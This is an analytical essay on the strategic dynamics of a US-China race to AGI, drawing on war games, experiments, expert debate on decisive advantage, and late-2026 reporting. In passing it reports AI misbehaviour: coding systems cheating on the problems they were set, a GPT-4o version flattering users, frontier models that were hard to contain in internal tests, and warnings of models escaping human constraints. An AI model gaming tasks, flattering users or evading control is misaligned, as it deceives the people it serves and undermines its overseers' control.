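German generals in 1914 and Japanese planners in 1941 feared that the balance of power was moving against them. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated the effect of this fear from that of ignorance about the opponent. When power shifts, the rising side cannot commit to not using its future strength. In the experiments, this inability sharply increased conflict. Hiding information from the players made no significant difference while power was shifting.

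In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising player made an offer to a declining one, who could accept it or fight. The odds of winning then shifted in the rising player's favour, and the two bargained again. Preventive wars were rarer when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could commit itself, and when players could talk or met repeatedly. High costs of fighting could nearly eliminate such wars, depending on the rising player's first offer.

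These results suggest that the speed of a buildup matters as well as its size, because a government that arms gradually gives its rival less reason to fight now rather than later. They also suggest that better intelligence does not always reassure a rival, which may be more frightened if it knows exactly how strong the government will become.

### Role-playing a race to AGI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which two teams play states and two play technology companies, typically the United States, China and firms such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which stands for two years, a team chooses up to two policies and divides up its research effort, in secret if it likes. A facilitator decides what happens. A team that builds the most advanced AI in the game, roughly AGI, rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*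 (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) discusses 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then often neglected it themselves until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its AI the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Some games included an earlier pause, before anyone reached AGI, and those games often went better.

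Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator told the parties how easy it would be to cheat, then secretly asked each whether it would comply. At least one party with substantial research capacity usually defected. Deals that teams rushed near the end of the game tended to fail. Teams had the best chance when they built trust over years and signed treaties with rigorous verification, though even then they usually had to roll for safety.

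In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that the losing side saw deployment as a threat to its existence, and that such attacks would be less likely if the sides had already agreed to leave every government its autonomy. They also noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up conventional forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

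The refusal to delay is striking because many of the players knew the risks well. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. But nothing happens to the players after a game ends, so a team that waits in the last turn gives up its chance of winning and, unlike real leaders, never benefits from a safer world.

Some of the other patterns come partly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the companies' racing is not a discovery. The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper, and they had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Players were mostly from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Those playing China usually took safety at least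 as seriously as those playing the United States, but this is better evidence of how Western players imagine China than of how China would behave.

A newer set of RAND exercises covers only the American side. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which players advise the US president. They learn that China's Communist Party has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

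Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant cutting short normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. These two judgements correspond roughly to the prize for coming first and the shared cost in Abraham and colleagues' model, so the players were reasoning much as the model assumes. But their beliefs were not assigned at random, and someone who already wanted to confront China may have found it easier to believe in a lasting first-mover advantage.

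The scenario also set China's moves in advance, so it can't show how a Chinese government would respond to an American race. Girven says the goal of RAND's wider series, 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios, is preparedness rather than prediction. In RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, players most needed to find out who was behind the attack. A race would make that harder to do calmly, since each government would already suspect the other.

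### Can volunteers stand in for governments?

One objection to these experiments is that survey respondents may not decide as presidents and generals do. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each given to both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many of the gaps in their attitudes come from the groups' basic make-up rather than the elites' expertise.

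Governments also decide in groups, but this may not correct individual errors. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments and found groups just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour confrontation, whether or not the group had a leader. In another experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. A state that holds back to reassure its rival may therefore find a committee harder to persuade than a single leader.

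Foreign policy professionals also face career pressures that a private questionnaire does not capture. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 members of Washington's foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500 American professionals in foreign policy and national security. Their views on China varied noticeably, but many perceived "hawkflation" or groupthink in the debate. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They found that confrontational choices became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own leanings.

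The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to hold for governments than its size. If volunteers fight less when power shifts slowly, officials may well do the same, but the share of volunteers who attack can't be used to estimate the chance that a state would. The evidence is most limited for China, where the surveys cover the public rather than leaders and mostly Westerners play the leadership in the AI exercises.

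## Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

The usual case for racing rests on the belief that the first country with AGI would gain an advantage, which guided the more aggressive players in RAND's exercises. A state might reasonably accept large risks to come first if coming second would leave it at its rival's mercy, but the same risks would be foolish if coming second only meant growing more slowly for a few years.

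### Four claims in one

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the argument that a lead in AI could be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. That October Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and then share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition.

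*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's shorter version, reported in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei has put more stress on the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the coming power "almost unimaginable" and said it was unclear whether political systems were mature enough to wield it. According to The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic rivals.

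Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing usually run together:

- AI could in principle give one superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to hold that advantage.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort.
- Racing for it is still the best policy after other countries have reacted.

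Those who claim that American control would be good often overlook the domestic risks. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. They agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but question whether the country would stay democratic, especially if a small group had built the system quickly and in secret. Amodei's rule is sensible, but the people applying it would be the same people it is meant to restrain.

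*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes widely differing forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then fits the shorter estimates better. By January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the programming at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But AGI could arrive years before it brings any military advantage, because factories would still have to be built and crews trained for the weapons it designs.

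### What second-strike forces would still do

Fearon's chapter in the RAND volume is the most detailed challenge to the idea that a lead in AI could be decisive against a nuclear power. To escape the threat of retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed essentially all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AGI would probably provide neither.

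A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys, moving its forces at random in ways no AI could predict, and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. A cyberattack that still got through would probably disable the weapons only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy them.

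An attacker must be almost certain of destroying each nuclear launcher to have a good chance of destroying them all. Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%. If AI raises the figure for each launcher to 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82%, but an attacker with no realistic test can't tell whether its true figure is 99% or 99.9%. The defender could also build 200 more launchers, which would lower the chance from 82% to 67%.

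Fearon thinks defence is even harder. A rival could overwhelm a missile shield with decoys and hypersonic missiles that change course at random. It could also avoid the shield. A government might hide small nuclear devices abroad, just as smugglers get large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

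If Fearon is right, both the reward for winning and the danger of losing are smaller than Aschenbrenner supposed. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with America's but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that fell far behind in AI would have the same protection. The winner could not conquer it, or force it to give way on anything it would risk nuclear war over. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this narrows the gap in value between first and second place, so a smaller shared risk is enough to make restraint worthwhile when the rival is restrained.

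Countries without nuclear weapons lack the protection of nuclear deterrence, as do disputed territories that a nuclear power might not risk its cities to defend. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore decide Taiwan's future even if it didn't let either great power defeat the other. But he expects AI to favour defenders in most land warfare, because attackers must expose themselves to cross ground.

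Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons. Being ahead of China would not protect Americans from that.

### Replies to Fearon

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were once hard to conceive of, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They are right, but their point doesn't help a government choose a policy. Fearon anticipates the objection and argues that if AGI might do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no way to prepare for it. Racing to get such power first would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

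A better objection is that Fearon's countermeasures take time to put in place. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol six years after Wohlstetter's team warned that American bombers were vulnerable. If AI compressed years of military research into months, a rival might not be able to adapt before the leader acted.

The leading state would face delays too, since it would have to build new sensors and interceptors. Cyberattack is the main exception, because software needs no new factories. Fearon concedes that a state that could disable its rival's military networks while protecting its own might gain a great conventional advantage, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether that is realistic. Cyberattack is the most plausible way for a lead to become dangerous quickly, which is a good reason to secure command systems now.

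Lieber and Press's estimates of missile accuracy also give Fearon's critics some support, since they suggest that forces that were once safe can become vulnerable within a few decades. Fearon's claim is therefore best understood to be that a nuclear power can probably keep its ability to retaliate, but only if it keeps working to protect it. He also has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims, so his reassurance doesn't extend to loss of control.

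### How far ahead a state would have to be

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that the gap between rivals may matter more than the level of AI either one reaches, though advocates of racing often write as if some level would be decisive in itself. For example, a state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Reaching AGI first would then do little to decide the outcome if the rival were a few months behind.

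A rival can stay close to the leader by training its own systems on the outputs of the leader's, or by stealing the leader's model. Security specialists rate protection on a five-level scale, where the top level means a company can resist the best-resourced government hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. A rival that can't keep up might also sabotage the leader.

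A rapid cycle of AI improving AI could open a gap before the rival had time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people are also most likely to lose control of the technology during such a cycle, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This risk lowers the chance that the winner gains a usable lead, but doesn't rule out such a lead.

Mateusz asks what a government would do with a lead that turned out to be large but not decisive. It might win a war against China, but with heavy losses. It might negotiate from a stronger position and still have to compromise. The most likely result could be a long stand-off like the Cold War, with more powerful weapons on both sides. Mateusz notes that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being much stronger than its opponents. America limited its effort in both wars, so they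 are imperfect evidence, but they show that superior power doesn't guarantee control.

### The Manhattan trap

Unlike Fearon, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive. They also assume that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about survival. They argue that racing is self-defeating if these assumptions hold.

If Chinese leaders expected an American system to make their nuclear deterrent ineffective, they would see the project as a threat to their country's existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was finished, perhaps using cyber weapons or conventional missiles to try to keep the war limited.

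If a lead in AI could be decisive, the risk of losing control of the AI would also be higher. A decisive system would have to outclass every other military and AI system of its time. That suggests very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Losing control would also have worse consequences, since an AI that could defeat any army could presumably defeat its owner's army too.

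Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and they reject all of them:

| How a race might avoid war | Why they think it fails |
|---|---|
| **The rival doesn't understand what AI could do** | It would not be racing, so there would be no need to race against it |
| **The rival doesn't know how close the leader is** | Data centres, power use and researchers' movements are too hard to hide |
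| **The rival expects to win** | The race would have to be so close that nobody could spare time for safety |

The need for a close race conflicts with Aschenbrenner's hope that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down near the end to make its AI safe. A lead large enough for this is also the most likely to alarm China. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, likewise argues that the coalition strategy is against America's security interests.

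### Where the self-defeat argument is weakest

The threat of preventive attack is less convincing than the threat of losing control. To stop the new system before it works, China would have to attack a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, over what might look like civilian research. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, find this hard to imagine, and add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

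Mueller suggests that China's leaders might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Katzke and Futerman cite the Intelligence Rising games, in which teams that were behind often attacked, but those players did not have to fear real retaliation.

Smaller attacks are more likely. A state might sabotage equipment, corrupt a rival's software or threaten its researchers, and hope that nobody could prove who was responsible. Mueller points out that the threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would benefit from damage to both projects. Such attacks could escalate, or merely delay the leader.

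The assumptions are also in tension, because an advantage is most likely to be decisive if it comes suddenly, but a sudden advance gives the rival less time to notice and attack. New data centres would provide some warning that a project was under way, but would not reveal which month it would succeed.

A government can have a reason to race even if its rival doesn't recognize AI's military value, though Katzke and Futerman claim otherwise. The rival could build powerful AI for commercial reasons and discover its military value later, and the government might want to be ahead before that happened. This is a weaker motive than fear of an active race, but some American advocates of racing may well have it.

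Finally, the argument shows that racing is dangerous, but not that it is always worse than holding back. Katzke and Futerman themselves imagine a case in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so a government that cared only about survival would go ahead. Katzke and Futerman answer that the problem is trust, since both countries would still prefer that neither build such a system. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, but it doesn't settle what a government should do if it is sure that its rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expressly take no position on that case. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

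### What leaders believe

Fearon could be right about the technology and Katzke and Futerman could still be right about the danger of war if, as Mueller argues, stability depends on what leaders believe AI will do, whether or not they are correct. The results for a country that is ahead differ greatly depending on both what AI can do and what leaders believe it will do.

| | Rival believes the lead will be decisive | Rival does not believe it |
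|---|---|---|
| **The lead would be decisive** | A large prize, with a serious risk of attack | A large prize, with less risk of attack |
| **The lead would not be decisive** | Little prize, with the same risk of attack | Ordinary military and economic competition |

The worst case for the leader is a false belief that its lead will be decisive, because the leader then risks an attack but has no decisive advantage to gain. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Slogans like Trump's add to the exaggeration. Companies also have a strong incentive to exaggerate, since grand predictions attract investment, and Mueller admits that the American government's statements carry little weight compared with theirs.

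*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes "mutually assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence in which each power threatens to disable any project aimed at superintelligence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, states would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would gain by racing. The proposal would thus use the threat of attack, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a danger of racing, to prevent racing.

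Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study, but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. Projects may also become so well protected against spies and hackers that only missiles could stop them. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. The scheme also requires every major power to recognise the threat in advance. Their criticism is persuasive against a permanent arrangement, but a few years' delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

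### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps draws nearly the opposite lesson from the importance of beliefs. She argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving quickly would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to forecast how others would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid misreading each other.

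A shorter period is safer only if racing doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. Suppose the risk of war is 2% a year for ten years, or about 18% in total. If racing halves the period but doubles the yearly risk, the total is still about 18%. If the yearly risk rises only to 3%, the total falls to about 14%. Kreps gives no reason to think the increase would be small, and Brundage, in the same volume, gives reasons to fear it would be large. AI companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they were reporting outside tests that lasted days or weeks.

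Kreps also assumes that governments can observe each other's progress through published test results, computing power and similar signs. Her argument relies heavily on this openness, which a race makes harder to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racers to become more secretive so that rivals can't copy their ideas. If openness is what makes AI development safer, slow and open development would have the same benefit.

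More information might not prevent a war. Quek's experiments suggest that a side that is falling behind may fight even when well informed. The Cold War comparison is also weak because American nuclear forces became much harder to destroy in the early 1960s, which makes it hard to tell how much of the later calm came from better understanding.

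## What is known about the United States and China

Before entering an arms race, a government that followed Glaser's theory would try to find out what its rival wants, which side can outbuild the other, how easy it is to attack, and how its buildup looks to other countries. In an AI race, it would also need to know how much rushing increases the risk of disaster. The evidence on all of this is incomplete, and much of it will be out of date within months.

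### What each government wants

American officials speak openly of dominance in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, makes "dominance in this global race" its main goal, according to *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to block state laws that conflict with a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance".

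It is less clear what officials mean by "dominance". The Action Plan predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military benefits, so the aim seems partly commercial. Other officials sound afraid. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed the idea that AI could end humanity and treated the lead over China as the real security concern. None of this shows that the United States is greedy in Glaser's sense, but a state that seeks superiority out of fear can look just like a greedy one, and a Chinese planner would find it hard to ignore the phrase "global AI dominance".

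Chinese officials use gentler language. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on governing AI by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown.

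The essay is some evidence that people near the top of the Chinese system take loss of control seriously, as they would have to in a stag hunt, but it is weak evidence because the warning required no sacrifice from China. Qing Yuan also complains in the essay that certain countries' repeated export controls have destroyed the trust needed for cooperation on military AI, and a warning of shared danger supports that complaint. Two months earlier, Beijing had rebuffed American "fearmongering" about AI. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), thought the Chinese leadership worried more about people using AI to tear society apart.

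China's actions can also be interpreted in more than one way. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The proposal resembles US export controls on chips, so it could be a defensive response, a way to gain leverage in negotiations, or a first step towards keeping the best Chinese models in China.

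Alvin Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the two countries have different goals. He thinks American companies are pursuing AGI while Chinese ones spread "good enough" AI through factories, phones and poorer countries. He notes that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to buy them, and none had been sold when he wrote. In his view, China is slowing down its own laboratories. But a government preparing for a long contest might do the same, accepting slower progress now to build up its own chipmakers. Some Chinese companies also have larger ambitions than Graylin suggests. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

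Restraint reveals a country's motives only if the country gives something up, and little known restraint by the United States or China meets that standard. China's smaller data centres aren't evidence of its motives, because it lacks the chips to fill bigger ones. Binding limits on America's fastest projects would meet the standard, but Washington has imposed none. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents, though *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI.

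At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the next day Trump said the two of them would "do some joint guardrails". Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining the truce.

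The most likely interpretation is that both governments fear coming second and would like an advantage if they could get one, but this is quite uncertain. AI policy also reveals little about China's claim to Taiwan, which is the ambition most likely to cause a war.

### The size of the American lead

Most measurements of the American lead compare closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

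Other estimates of the lag differ. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported a longer lag for cyberattack and cyberdefence in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Graylin** | Leading models of each country | 2 to 3 months |
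| **Raschka** | Benchmark scores, open-weight and closed | About 3 months |
| **Mozilla** | Length of tasks, open-weight and closed | 4.4 months |
| **Epoch AI** | Cyber skills, open-weight and closed | 6 to 7 months |
| **President Trump** | Not specified | About a year |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because of the tests used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the gap with a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Models from different periods may get similar scores on a test that has become too easy, which makes the follower look closer than it is.

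The gap may also be shrinking. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued, but the trends may not continue, because following a leader is easier than overtaking one.

All the measurements leave out models that companies have not released. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If American companies' private models are six months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' are two months ahead, then a three-month American lead in public models would mean a real lead of seven months. Trump's estimate of a year might take unreleased models into account, or it might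 be a guess.

Computing power is the clearest American advantage. In November Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares only two sites, but it fits other evidence that China is short of advanced chips. However, China has plenty of electricity, and Graylin writes that it adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

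Computing power matters because a good model is of limited use without the machines to run it. A country with a slightly worse model and a tenth of the computing power can run far fewer AI systems as researchers, programmers or hackers. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to stay close behind the United States and to be limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI. By Glaser's measure of power, the United States can outbuild China for now, which favours racing, but whether it gains anything depends on how long its lead lasts.

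### How long a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that racing ahead also speeds up the rival. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, the company's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this approach would succeed. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, so other companies knew where to put their effort. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

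Rivals can also train their models on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies did this to its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Rivals can steal from the leader as well. Brundage cites a reported 2023 break-in at OpenAI and the alleged theft of trade secrets from Google.

Graylin thinks Americans overstate the role of copying. He says researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that most or all laboratories distil one another's models. American companies also learn from Chinese work. Cursor built a coding model by adapting China's Kimi K2.5, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how R1 had been made. Both Graylin's account and the one he disputes imply that a lead in ideas does not last long.

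Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and on skills that can't be downloaded. They think AI is different, but AI runs on those chips, so part of the American lead depends on manufacturing and could also last for decades.

The claim that racing speeds up the rival is well supported, but racing could still benefit the leader. If China is always four months behind and the United States develops a capability a year earlier, China also gets it a year earlier, and everyone has a year less to make it safe. But a four-month lead is worth more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every six months, the lead makes the leader's systems 1.6 times as capable. If it doubles every three months, the same lead makes them 2.5 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson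 doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal for a short time.

Racing may also frighten the rival into moving faster. A Chinese commentary on China-US Focus treats Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, as a reason for China to seek "independent and controllable" technology even more urgently. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can create one in this way, since each side takes the other's spending as proof that the race is real.

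Graylin makes a similar case against American chip controls. He observes that the gap between the two countries' models shrank from more than a year to two or three months while Washington was tightening the controls, and that they have pushed China to develop its own chips. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them, and by his own account Chinese chips are still one or two generations behind the best Western ones. The controls have probably delayed China's data centres much more than its models.

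### Attack, defence and what a rival can see

AI has made some kinds of cyberattack much cheaper. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Criminals and spies are already benefiting, and CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI.

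Neither finding shows that attack now has the advantage over a well-prepared defender. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The cyber centre said the attacks it had seen were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Neither organisation measured how much a defender must spend to offset an attacker's $168, which Jervis would want to know.

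On current evidence, attackers seem to have an advantage against the many hospitals, water companies and small firms with poor security, but it is unclear whether they have one against military networks. If American models led in cyber skills, they would help the United States fix flaws in its own software before Chinese models could find them. The American models could also find flaws in Chinese software, so Beijing would have reason to feel less safe even if Washington wanted only to defend itself.

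Distinguishing military from civilian AI is a bigger problem. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the two are deeply intertwined and often work identically. A nuclear programme has recognisable buildings, but a data centre looks the same whether its models are being used to design drugs or plan a cyberattack. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to see a state's military and commercial secrets.

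*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, classifies the rivalry between the United States and China mainly as a "latent" arms race. In such a race, states compete for resources that could later produce military strength, such as chips, computing power and talent, rather than for weapons. The thesis links latent races more closely with war than races in finished weapons. This is worrying if it holds, because there is no purely defensive kind of data centre that a state could buy to reassure its rival.

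The two uses are easier to tell apart once armed forces adopt a model, because troops have to train with it and commanders have to change their plans, and a rival can observe some of this. Graylin says that the Pentagon can take more than twelve months to approve a model for its most sensitive work, and that American planners reportedly used a 20-month-old model for operations against Iran. A Chinese paper, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), mentions reports that American forces used AI to select targets in Iran.

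Slow adoption also reduces the military value of a short lead, except, again, in cyber operations. If the United States is three months ahead but needs twelve months to put a model into service, Chinese forces will be using an equivalent model first as long as they need less than nine.

### What haste costs

Brundage argues that competition is already making AI companies less careful. Part of his evidence is that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy reserving the right to relax its safeguards if competitors did so. Periods of outside testing have also become shorter. Brundage doubts that this is because companies got better at testing, since they should then have caught more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and popular coding systems were cheating on the problems they were supposed to solve.

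Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, and that the models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Employees know the systems better than outsiders do, but those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

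The same report also contains evidence that competition has not eliminated caution about releases. The companies had not released the models, even though each knew that the other was close behind. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Dario Amodei has also proposed to "pace the frontier". Thorbecke notes that two of his fiercest competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, agreed, but she calls the phrase "incredibly hollow". Competition may do more damage before a release, since a company can lose control of a model that it never sells.

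China's experience also suggests that competition doesn't have to lower standards. Graylin describes its AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world, with government review of models before public release, and Chinese companies have still narrowed the gap with American ones. Much of that regulation may concern political content, which would do little to prevent loss of control, but it shows that a country can require approval before release and still compete.

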